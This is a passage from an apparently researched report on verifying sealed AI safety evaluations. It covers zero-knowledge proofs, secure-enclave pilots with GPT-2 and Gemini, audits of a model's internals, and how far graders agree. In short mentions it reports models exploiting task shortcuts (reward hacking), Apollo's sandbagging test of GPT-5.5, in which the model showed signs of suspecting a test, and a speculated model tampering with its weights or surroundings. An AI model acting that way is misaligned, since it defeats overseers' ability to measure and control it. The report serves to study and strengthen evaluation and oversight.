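FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser rule than requiring each to be the most likely token. It doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a truncated answer as complete. In the invented dispute, a developer could use this last gap to cut an answer off just before the dangerous part. Sable's proofs cover every token, the random choices and where the model stopped.

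### The cost of proving the invented test

The invented answers average 500 tokens. With the question and the instructions, each transcript might come to 1,000 tokens, and the proof has to cover all of them. Suppose the model has 32 billion parameters and proving takes 0.5 picoseconds per parameter and token. The whole test then takes

2,000 × 1,000 × 32 billion × 0.5 picoseconds = 32,000 seconds,

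or about nine hours on one GPU. At the rental price that Solberg uses, this would cost about $22, compared with a few dollars for a rerun. DeepProve, at its speed for Gemma 3, would take 16 days.

FlashProve would need about five hours to generate proofs for 2,000 transcripts from Llama 4 Maverick. The proofs would fill 38 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take the auditor more than nine hours, longer than the developer would spend generating them.

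The auditor may not need all 2,000 proofs. As with random openings, about 270 would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 22 rewritten answers, and they would take a little over an hour of GPU time. Opening 270 transcripts would expose about five dangerous answers, but zero-knowledge proofs could keep the answers secret too.

The GPU time needed for a proof grows in proportion to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. A model ten times as large that uses all its weights for each token would take about 90 GPU-hours. Llama 4 Maverick is more than twelve times the size of Qwen2.5-32B but takes less GPU time to prove, because it uses fewer parameters for each token.

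Long texts are harder because a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. At 16,384 tokens, these comparisons account for about half of Sable's work. If the invented test consisted of 2,000 agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each, it would contain a hundred times as many tokens, and each token would take roughly five times as long to prove. The proof would take about 4,700 GPU-hours instead of nine and cost around $12,000, which a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on training could easily afford. The practical obstacle is memory, since a 16,384-token proof already fills three quarters of the memory on the GPU that Solberg used.

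*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, describes real-time proofs for the largest models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. Proofs of sealed results can be slower, because an arbiter can wait a week for one.

### Cheaper proofs from random samples

A full proof covers every step of the computation. Several newer systems check only a random part of it, which takes less computation but misses some cheating.

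*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit companies that sell access to a model. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary customer's, and the company later has to prove how it answered them. The proof measures how far the scores behind each answer were from those of the committed model in ideal arithmetic, so it doesn't require an exact repeat. Honest rounding produces a stable pattern of small differences, while a cheaper model produces larger ones.

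Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest company cheats on at least 10% of requests, because cheating on fewer would save little money. In their example, the check detects only 1% of the bad answers and never flags an honest company. Auditing about 3,000 requests then gives a 95% chance of catching the company. That is a very small number for a service that handles billions of requests a day. The prototype slowed the server by only about 1%.

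IMMACULATE is well suited to checking whether the public is getting the model that the developer tested. It is poorly suited to catching the 22 rewritten answers, which make up 1.1% of the transcripts. At the same 1% recognition rate, the auditor would need about 27,000 audits, but the test has only 2,000 transcripts. Guo and colleagues also exclude cheats that require extra computing, though a developer might willingly use more computing to get a safer-looking score. Their auditor must also pass as a normal user, which is difficult when asking 2,000 questions about dangerous biology.

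Anchuri and colleagues check a single answer by following a few random paths backwards through the model. A neural network has layers of simple units, each calculating a number from the numbers in the layer before. The company commits to all these numbers in a Merkle tree. The checker picks a random unit in the last layer and recalculates its number from its inputs and the committed weights. The checker then picks one of those inputs and repeats the process until the path reaches the original question. Testing scattered units works less well, because a false answer often causes visible errors only in the later layers.

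This takes the company milliseconds instead of minutes. The method's formal guarantee applies only if the company used a model that behaves very differently from the right one. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the numbers for Llama-2-7B and an image classifier, and none escaped detection, but they only conjecture that better forgeries are hard to find. The method isn't zero-knowledge, since every check reveals the weights that lead into one unit. The researchers suggest ways to hide these weights, which would make the proofs slower.

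In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026), an independent researcher whose project is separate from Anthropic's, tries to keep the weights secret while letting the company run its model exactly as usual. The server records its intermediate numbers as it answers. Afterwards, a second program commits to them and proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation are correct to within ordinary rounding error. Each piece starts from the server's recorded numbers, so small errors don't build up from one piece to the next. In tests on five models, the rounding limits didn't reject any of several million honestly computed pieces.

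The number of samples depends on how much cheating the system has to catch:

| Share of bad computation or tokens that it must catch | Samples per answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 315 |
| 30% | 615 |
| 20% | 981 |
| 10% | 2,073 |

These sample counts are high because the samples are chosen by a hash of the company's own commitments, so the company can retry until it gets samples it likes. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and keeps the company's overall chance of cheating successfully below 1 in 2⁴⁰. If someone else supplies the random numbers, 153 samples are enough at the 50% level, though with a weaker guarantee of 1 in 2²⁰.

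The system guarantees nothing below the chosen threshold. At the default of 50%, Song writes, a company could skip just under half of the computation or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. This makes the method almost useless against rewritten transcripts, because a stock refusal in place of a helpful answer would break the rules only in its first word or two. Song says the system isn't meant to catch small changes to the output.

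The experiments are also at an early stage. Song made a proof with 153 samples for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using about seven and a half minutes of GPU time. Song hasn't yet proved that this version hides everything it is meant to hide. The test on a 4-billion-parameter model used only six samples. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the proof covered one part of the system and exposed the weights it involved.

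### The model that was proved and the model that was served

Full proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve both replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers. This version doesn't always give the same answer as the original. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version of its model differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

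A developer that ran its safety test on the ordinary model therefore couldn't prove most of its transcripts later, even if they were all genuine. It would have to run the test on the whole-number version from the start, which might change the score slightly. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two other Qwen models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and within 1.7 on school maths. The invented developer's 1.9% is 1.1 points below its limit, so a change of that size could put it over, although nobody has measured the effect on tests of dangerous abilities.

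The developer could remove the discrepancy by giving customers the whole-number version as well. Solberg wrote server software for this. With one request at a time, the whole-number version generated text slightly faster than a common compressed version of the same model. With 32 requests at once, it ran at 79% of the compressed version's speed, and it was much slower at processing long prompts. Song's method avoids the substitution but requires the tolerances described above.

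A proof also depends on the program that checks it. Anthropic's team used the language Lean to write computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is secure. They also wrote two checkers, a slow one that they verified in Lean and a fast one for everyday use, and the two agreed on every test. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. An arbiter who relied on a proof would want an independent expert to have made that comparison before the dispute.

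### Questions, grades and later behaviour

If all of this works and the hypothetical developer proves that its sealed model gave all 2,000 answers, the second evaluator could no longer claim that somebody had rewritten 22 of them. It could still object that the developer had proved only its best run or had dropped the hardest questions beforehand. Keeping the questions secret makes such selection harder to notice, because outsiders know only that the model gave these answers to some fixed list.

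A proof also would not settle an argument about the grades. The developer could prove the grading computation too if another AI model did it, perhaps for as much as the first proof cost. If people did the grading, the developer could prove only that their marks add up to 38.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a certificate for a model's behaviour on a fixed set of audit questions may not hold when the model is in use. The second evaluator's 6% could therefore come from asking new questions of the same model that the developer used in its proof.

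## Prototypes and pilots that run evaluations in secure enclaves

Even the fastest full proofs take dozens of times as much computing as running the model, and they work only on a whole-number version of it. A secure enclave runs the ordinary model at close to normal speed, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software that ran. But everyone has to trust the company that made the chip.

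That signed statement, called an attestation, can rule out made-up transcripts, which a commitment alone can't do. If an enclave produced the transcripts and signed their hash together with the model's hash, nobody has to reproduce the run years later to check that the transcripts are real.

### How a chip vouches for its software

The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys this key when the enclave stops. A cloud company that inspected the enclave's memory on its own machine would find only encrypted data.

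The attestation covers the software in layers. As the enclave starts, each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip signs these hashes together with a public key that the enclave has just created. Before sending anything secret, a user checks that:

- the signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate
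- the statement contains a random number that the user has just supplied, which rules out an old statement
- the hashes match the software that the user has agreed to trust.

The user can then encrypt the secret so that only this enclave can read it.

A matching hash is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the software does. Ideally, its makers publish the source code and ensure that anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. Even one person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution. The chip's lowest-level software is closed-source, so users have to trust the manufacturer about that part.

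### From approved code to agreed outputs

An enclave normally keeps one customer's secrets from the cloud company. An evaluation has two customers, who also want to keep secrets from each other. They can do this easily if they agree on one public program. For example, two millionaires could find out who is richer by sending their bank balances to an enclave whose program gives only that answer and then deletes everything.

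With PySyft, OpenMined's software for such arrangements, an evaluation goes as follows:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the questions and the test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Each asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
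4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the questions to write code against.
5. Each uploads its code and its secret files through an encrypted connection.
6. Each reviews and approves the other's code. The enclave runs nothing until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party they chose beforehand, or to both.

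The code may itself contain trade secrets, so PySyft lets each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers but not sending data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, because the hidden parts can't send the evaluator's questions out.

A dishonest evaluator could also use the agreed output to leak secrets, by writing a test program that hides pieces of the weights in its results. If the only output is a count out of 2,000, as in the invented example, it can carry at most 11 bits, which is useless to a thief. The 2,000 transcripts are far too small to hold all the weights, but they could easily hold smaller secrets, such as the developer's hidden instructions to the model. So the more evidence the parties release from the enclave for a possible dispute,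 the more carefully they have to review the test program.

### A prototype with a public log

For several years, researchers have proposed running private tests in enclaves. TRUCE, a 2024 system, hid the test questions from the model's owner and could also hide the model's weights from the test's owner. It could use either enclaves, which added little to the running time, or purely cryptographic methods, which took much more computing.

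Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, add a public record and a link to the model that customers later use. Their design has three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer loads it into a separate enclave that compresses it. This enclave signs a statement linking the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one. The step is optional.
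2. **Audit.** The auditor loads the questions and test code, and the developer loads the model. The enclave runs the test and outputs a single overall result. It signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
3. **Use.** A customer sends a prompt to a model in another enclave, which refuses to run unless the model's hash matches the one in the log. The customer gets the reply with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

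If the developer's public service used the third step, the second evaluator in the invented dispute would have a signed record showing that the audited model had given it the dangerous answers, so the developer couldn't reply that the evaluator had tested a different version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that users could take such evidence to a regulator to show that an audit had missed something. The developer wouldn't have to unseal anything, so it couldn't block the complaint by refusing.

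A test of the audit step used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic output. The enclave ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
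| GPU, no enclave | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10%, but it cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor with no enclave, mainly because it needed a larger machine. The paper puts the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but this figure matches the ordinary processor. By the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much. At the enclave's speed, generating the million tokens of the invented test would take more than six days and cost $58, even with such a small model.

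Most of this overhead came from the lack of a GPU, and later pilots have used GPUs that have their own enclaves. Compression is a more lasting concern, because the compressed model may not score the same as the full one. On the toxicity benchmark, the compressed model produced toxic output for 2.4% of prompts and the full model for 2.6%, a difference of one prompt in 500, but the compressed model did worse at general knowledge and summarising. The statement from the preparation step shows that the compressed model was made from the full one, but not that the two would score alike on dangerous biology.

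An arbiter called in later would find the log entry, with its hashes and the result. If the developer has kept the model and the auditor has kept the questions and code, the arbiter can check all of them against the log and run the test again in a new enclave. But the original answers are gone, because the enclave starts with blank memory, has no permanent storage, and released only the overall result. Someone who thought the grading too lenient could regrade only the answers from a new run. The test program could avoid this by also producing an encrypted copy of the transcripts and adding their Merkle root to the log.

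A log could also expose tests that a developer ran and then hid. In this design, the enclave publishes a signed key when it starts and a signed result when it finishes. If the log recorded both, outsiders could see which runs started but have no published result.

### A rehearsal with GPT-2

The first pilot between two organisations took place in 2024 and used no secret models or data. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe how OpenMined worked on it with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from the biology question set CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The enclave combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud.

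A researcher wrote the test code using fake versions of the model and data. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code and the rules for its use. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

The pilot put only five questions to GPT-2, a small, old model, so it provides no evidence about large evaluations. It was more useful as a test of whether two organisations could agree on a computation, though this was an easy case because the model's design was public, Anthropic didn't have to hide any code, and no lawyers were needed to protect the model. Participants still found the security details hard to follow and asked for something as simple as the padlock that browsers show for a secure website.

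Only the researcher who started the run received the results, and the enclave then deleted whatever remained inside it. Both sides could see a log of what each had done during the project. In a dispute, an arbiter could use the log to check who had approved which code, but would depend on the researcher's copy for the results.

### Testing Gemini on questions Google couldn't see

Both sides in the 2026 pilot had real secrets. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it separately. According to Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google, the company had previously protected outside evaluators' questions through contracts and a policy of not logging them.

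AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the benchmarking organisation MLCommons. The questions came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave ran on a single H100 GPU with an Intel processor in Google's cloud.

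AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff grade them. OpenMined confirms that Google saw neither the questions nor the answers in both tests. The evaluators never saw the weights. MINT Research, citing an account by AVERI's Carly Tryens, reports that the work took place in July and August 2026. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, while the public got a description of the method but no score.

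The joint technical report doesn't give the number of questions either, so outsiders can't judge how informative the test was. The pilot does show that a large AI company will load a commercial model into an enclave alongside questions the company can't read. Half of the report's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and the rest come from the other participants, so an independent assessment of the pilot would still be useful.

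The participants acknowledge several shortcuts. Rewriting Gemini to use only publicly available components would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code stayed closed. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of that code or limit all of it to approved functions. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation.

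Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, based on earlier measurements by NVIDIA, not on the pilot. They found that the main obstacle was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

### Who could reopen the Gemini result

In the pilot, only AVERI could read the answers, so Google had to trust AVERI to keep them intact and grade them fairly. In a dispute over sealed results, the developer usually holds the transcripts, and outsiders worry that it has altered them.

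| Evaluation | What leaves the enclave | Where an arbiter would look |
|---|---|---|
| *Attestable Audits* | one overall result | the public log, the developer's weights and the auditor's questions |
| 2024 pilot | results, to the researcher who started the run | the researcher's copy and the shared log |
| 2026 test by AVERI | encrypted answers that AVERI can read | AVERI's files, Google's weights and the confidential report |

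If Google thought that AVERI had graded a harmless answer as a violation, it would need to see the answer to dispute the grade. It would probably also need to see the question, which would spoil it for future tests. An arbiter could read both on Google's behalf, but would first have to know that AVERI's copy matched what left the enclave. The enclave could have made this possible to check by signing a Merkle root of the questions and answers and giving it to both sides. Trask and colleagues don't describe such a step, say how long AVERI keeps the answers, or give Google a procedure for contesting a grade.

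A later evaluation could easily include all of this. Its contract could name an arbiter and require the evaluator to keep the files for as long as either side may raise a dispute.

The arbiter would still have to interpret grading rules that AVERI helped write, since AVERI's representatives sat on the MLCommons groups that defined AILuminate's hazards and violations. That experience probably makes AVERI a better grader, but AVERI is poorly placed to judge an appeal against its own grades.

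Money raises a similar question about independence. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, said it took no payment for the Gemini work. According to MINT Research, AVERI refuses cash from the leading AI companies but accepts free access to models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested that in future paid audits, the audited company should be allowed to pay the auditor but not choose it.

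### Using an enclave only after a dispute begins

The hypothetical developer could seal its results as usual and use an enclave only when the second evaluator reported 6%. The developer would load its weights into the enclave, which would check that their hash matched the sealed one. The second evaluator would load its own questions, and neither side would have to show the other what it had loaded.

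If the sealed model also gave useful help on about 6% of those questions, the two sides would know that they had tested the same model and that the difference had to come from the questions, the setup or the grading. A result near 2% would instead suggest that the public service was running another version or different safeguards. The enclave could also rerun the developer's 2,000 questions and grade both sets of answers under each side's rules. The four resulting rates would show how much of the gap came from the questions and how much from the grading, but an arbiter would still have to decide which rules were right.

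The computing would be cheap, but the legal work and code review could take a long time, and the two sides would be on bad terms once a dispute had begun. It would be sensible for the developer and an auditor to settle the contract and approve the code when the developer seals its results, before either knows whom a dispute would favour.

This approach can't show that the developer's original transcripts were genuine, because the developer made them outside an enclave. The auditor would have to compare them with a new run, and rounding differences make that comparison difficult. If the developer expects that kind of dispute, it should run the original test in an enclave.

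### Access to the model's inner workings

The pilots tested the model only by sending it questions and reading its answers. Some safety claims can't be adequately checked this way. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives three examples: abilities that a model suppresses during tests, hidden mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove but only partly removed. An evaluator looks for these in the model's internal numbers, which also contain the developer's most valuable secrets.

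The paper proposes an enclave with a standard set of measuring tools. Evaluators could take measurements inside the model without seeing its weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information they could take away. The system has three versions, which differ in whom the participants have to trust. The paper treats the enclave technology as ready for use, but the measuring tools are only a design and still need to be built and tested.

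Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tried something similar with Tinfoil, which sells enclave services. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), Tinfoil's own account, describes a test on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, spread over eight GPUs. The evaluators used vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute that copies out a model's internal numbers as it runs. The enclave added 33% to 38% to the running time with this tool attached, and about 5% to 7% in normal use.

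The percentages leave out the slowdown from the tool itself. To copy out the numbers, the tool has to switch off a shortcut that lets the GPU replay a long series of instructions at once. In one set of timings, a job took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave, which is nearly a fivefold slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better design could recover some of the speed. The figures come from a vendor with a product to sell, but the test shows that enclaves can now hold a very large model. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology.

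Restricting what can leave the enclave makes later disputes harder to resolve. Suppose an evaluator concludes from a model's internal computations that the model is hiding an ability, and the developer disagrees. The data behind that conclusion may never have left the enclave, because releasing it could expose the weights. The arbiter would need a second session with the same weights and tools, so the parties would have to seal the measuring code along with the questions.

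The US government is also studying enclave evaluations. In March 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined to use PySyft and its successors for testing AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement doesn't name a model or developer, or say what evaluators should keep in case of a dispute.

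### What the participants have to trust

According to Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantees hold as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against the user. That is a reasonable assumption when neither has a stake in the result. In the 2026 pilot, however, Google was both the cloud company and the developer of the model under test, and its services checked the attestation. AVERI's protection against dishonesty by Google therefore depended partly on Google. Google could in principle have vouched for an enclave running different software, though there is no sign that it did.

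The 2024 pilot divided roles more cleanly, although it had nothing to protect. Microsoft owned the machines, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute had to rely on the other for these tasks. A developer with a valuable model may not want to copy that arrangement, because using an outside host makes the safety of its weights, as well as the evaluator's questions, depend on the enclave. If the developer hosts the enclave itself, its weights stay on its own premises and only the questions depend on the enclave's security.

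Enclaves have also had security flaws. Researchers have found ways to infer secrets from timing or from patterns in encrypted memory, and to cause errors in a chip that they can exploit. Other attacks make the processor use the wrong part of memory. Many of these attacks require control of the machine, which the host has. A developer that hosts its own evaluation is therefore in the best position to extract the questions, and it has a motive to do so. Manufacturers fix known flaws, and users can refuse to send data to a chip that lacks the latest fixes.

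The software around the chip can also have flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an outside review of the enclaves in which Meta processes WhatsApp messages with AI. These enclaves use the same AMD and NVIDIA technologies as the 2024 pilot. The reviewers found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Meta has far more security engineers than most evaluators do, so a one-off setup for an evaluation is unlikely to be more secure without a similar review.

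One response is to run the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy, because each party can rely on whichever attestation it trusts. It also makes the secrets less safe, because a single broken enclave can leak them. Sealing a file with two different hashes has the same trade-off.

A developer with a chip's leaked signing key could backdate an attestation, just as it could backdate a commitment with a forged timestamp. If others had copied the attestation's entry in a public log before the leak, that entry would still be good evidence, unless somebody secretly held the key when it was made.

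### What an attestation can't vouch for

An enclave runs whatever test it receives, so an attestation, like a zero-knowledge proof, can't show whether the developer dropped the hardest questions beforehand. The attestation would also be valid if the prompts were poorly written, the model had too few attempts, or the developer left out safeguards that normally run outside the model.

A developer could also load a specially prepared, safer version of its model. The attestation would correctly identify that version by its hash, but this would reveal the substitution only if somebody compared the hash with that of the model the public uses. The technical report on the Gemini pilot doesn't describe such a comparison. The signed replies in *Attestable Audits* would provide one, but the developer would have to run its whole public service in enclaves.

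Secure enclaves are less suited to testing agents than to running lists of questions. An enclave protects secrets by restricting what its software can send out, but an agent that browses the web has to send requests, and a search query could reveal a test question. Evaluators can put a closed practice network inside the enclave, but giving the agent access to live websites would weaken the protection.

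Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also make tests of very capable models safer. If a model tampered with its own weights or surroundings, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop. The mechanism they describe would need added checks that continue while the model runs, because the chip hashes the software as it loads. They warn in their report that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash.

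If a program grades the answers, it can run inside the enclave, and the attestation can then identify it. AVERI's staff graded the Gemini answers outside the enclave, so the attestation doesn't cover their grades.

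## Evaluators' reports on which findings depend on judgement

AVERI's grading of the Gemini answers is one of several parts of an evaluation that no rerun can settle. Somebody also chose the questions, decided how hard to press the model, and had to work out what the score meant. Evaluators and developers have written a good deal about these choices since 2025, and their accounts suggest the following division:

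| Part of the evaluation | What a sealed record or a rerun can settle | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | which questions were on the sealed list | whether the list covers the danger |
| Drawing out the ability | which prompts and settings the tester logged | whether a skilled user would have got more out of the model |
| Tools and budget | what the model could use and how much computing it spent | how much a real attacker would spend |
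| Grading | whether these are the original grades, and whether a grading program repeats them | whether the grades are right |
| Step from score to claim | the arithmetic, and whether the score is below a limit fixed in advance | whether the limit is in the right place |

### Questions, effort and budget

A test of dangerous abilities can cover only some of the ways to cause harm. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) recommends writing down, before a trial starts, the stages of an attack that the trial will cover, which it calls a "threat chain". If a developer sealed this record, an arbiter could later confirm that nobody had narrowed the test after seeing bad results. The arbiter would still have to judge whether the developer had left out a stage that matters.

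A score can depend heavily on how much effort the tester makes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) focuses on the harness, which is the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules around a model. It cites a UK government test on simulated computer networks, in which raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the top budget, so the score was a lower bound on what the model could do.

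A rerun of that test would stop at 100 million tokens again. But an auditor with the sealed weights could try a billion tokens, which would be a new experiment and probably a more useful one. If both sides agree on a larger budget, they can settle part of a dispute about effort by running the new test.

OpenAI wants reports to state which of three claims a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards hold, or how it compares with other models. Each claim needs a different harness. A fixed harness suits comparisons but can make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI's advice deserves some caution because it is addressed to the people who evaluate the company. OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own software for AI agents, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a risk. But most of the advice would raise scores for dangerous abilities,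 which isn't obviously in OpenAI's interest.

In July 2026, AI institutes and offices from ten governments, including the US, the UK and the EU, gave more detailed instructions in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. An evaluator should split the questions into three sets: two to five questions for a first look, about 70–80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the rest for the reported score. The evaluator shouldn't look at the last set until the adjustments are finished, and should record every setting tried and discarded. Sealing that record would help in a dispute. If an arbiter found from it that the developer had tested two prompts in one afternoon, for example, the arbiter could reasonably conclude that the developer had made little effort.

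Interpreting the results also takes judgement. The evaluator METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks, and excluding those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Both figures come from the same runs, so repeating the runs exactly wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

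Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when given reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Honest experts could read those transcripts and disagree about how reassuring the correct answers are.

### Trials with human participants

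Some evaluations measure people instead of the model. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with an AI model and another without it, and the difference in their results is the uplift. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues approached 53 experts and, in July and August 2025, interviewed 16 who had run or were running such trials. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company, so the findings provide little evidence about how developers run trials internally.

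The interviews covered 16 trials, all but one randomized. Six were about biology. The 16 trials ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The experts expected not to publish three of them because of trade secrets or security.

Paskov and colleagues sort the experts' difficulties into nine kinds. Researchers struggle to set realistic tasks and to decide which tools the comparison group may use. They can't recruit real attackers, and volunteers differ in how well they use AI. During a trial the model may change, participants may share answers or secretly use AI, and their expectations may affect how they perform. Afterwards, secrecy limits what researchers can report, and the results go out of date.

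Several of these difficulties also explain why nobody can rerun a trial exactly. "It's not a static benchmark that you can just rerun," said one expert. Another described a public model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted, after an update that left the researchers without access to the old version. Sealed weights would solve that problem if the developer also kept the filters and hidden prompts. But the original volunteers have already done the task once, and new ones will be different people. A third expert pointed out that even the same group would perform differently six months later, because people are getting used to AI.

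An arbiter could still regrade the original work. If the researchers sealed each participant's plan and conversation with the model, new experts could score the plans without knowing who had used AI. One interviewee also suggested registering in advance what the results would imply about the real world, which would make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a finding can depend on how the scores are interpreted. In a small trial, novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam, a new model, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Experts chose the indicators of a good plan and how much each should count. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, the report says it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. A sceptic could accept every score but argue that such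 a small trial might easily miss a real effect. Opening the sealed files wouldn't settle that disagreement, though a larger trial might.

### How often graders agree

Researchers usually report agreement between graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about what chance would produce. They calculate it in several ways, so figures from different studies are only roughly comparable.

The closest match to the invented biology test is in *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well a model resisted pressure to give dangerous help, and 50 answers for how usable their dangerous content was. They didn't know which model had produced which text. They agreed closely, but one was consistently stricter. On the 50 answers, the experts' averages were 46, 44 and 36 out of 100, so if a developer had set a limit of 40,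 passing would have depended on which expert did the scoring.

Jin and colleagues also compared the experts with an AI grader. The grader ranked the texts in a broadly similar order but scored them much higher, by 18.4 points for dangerous content and 23.8 points for resistance to pressure. Because a high resistance score means a safer model, the grader made models look more dangerous on one scale and safer on the other. Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models, but a developer with a fixed limit also needs the scores themselves to be accurate.

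The grader was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might do better. It also seemed to give higher scores to answers from other GPT models. It scored the dangerous content of GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other AI graders, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other companies' models. This is a reason to be careful about letting a developer's own model grade its tests, even though the bias made the GPT models look worse here.

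In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers about mental health on eight five-point scales. They agreed very little, despite having detailed descriptions of every score and a 90-minute practice session. Answers about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed, and answers about attention disorders were the least disputed.

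Interviews afterwards explained some of this. On the "boundaries" scale, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because hardly any reminded the user that they were talking to an AI. Another thought an answer only had to suggest professional help and not pose as therapy. Each applied their standard consistently, so adding more graders wouldn't average out the difference, and the mean of their scores would represent a standard that neither of them held.

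Better instructions can help evaluators agree. In the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, clinicians with little training gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time, depending on the question. They rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging" in 7% of ratings, a category the AI grader never used. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later round with training, practice and a form of 30 specific items. In that round, all three clinicians agreed on 74.7% of the ratings, and nearly all the rest split two to one. The scoring categories had also changed, and all six clinicians worked for the company that developed the test, so training may not explain all of the improvement.

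Three other studies had people grade AI conversations. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether answers broke a stated rule. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covered conversations with adolescents, and its ten clinicians held two calibration sessions. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used 27 clinicians.

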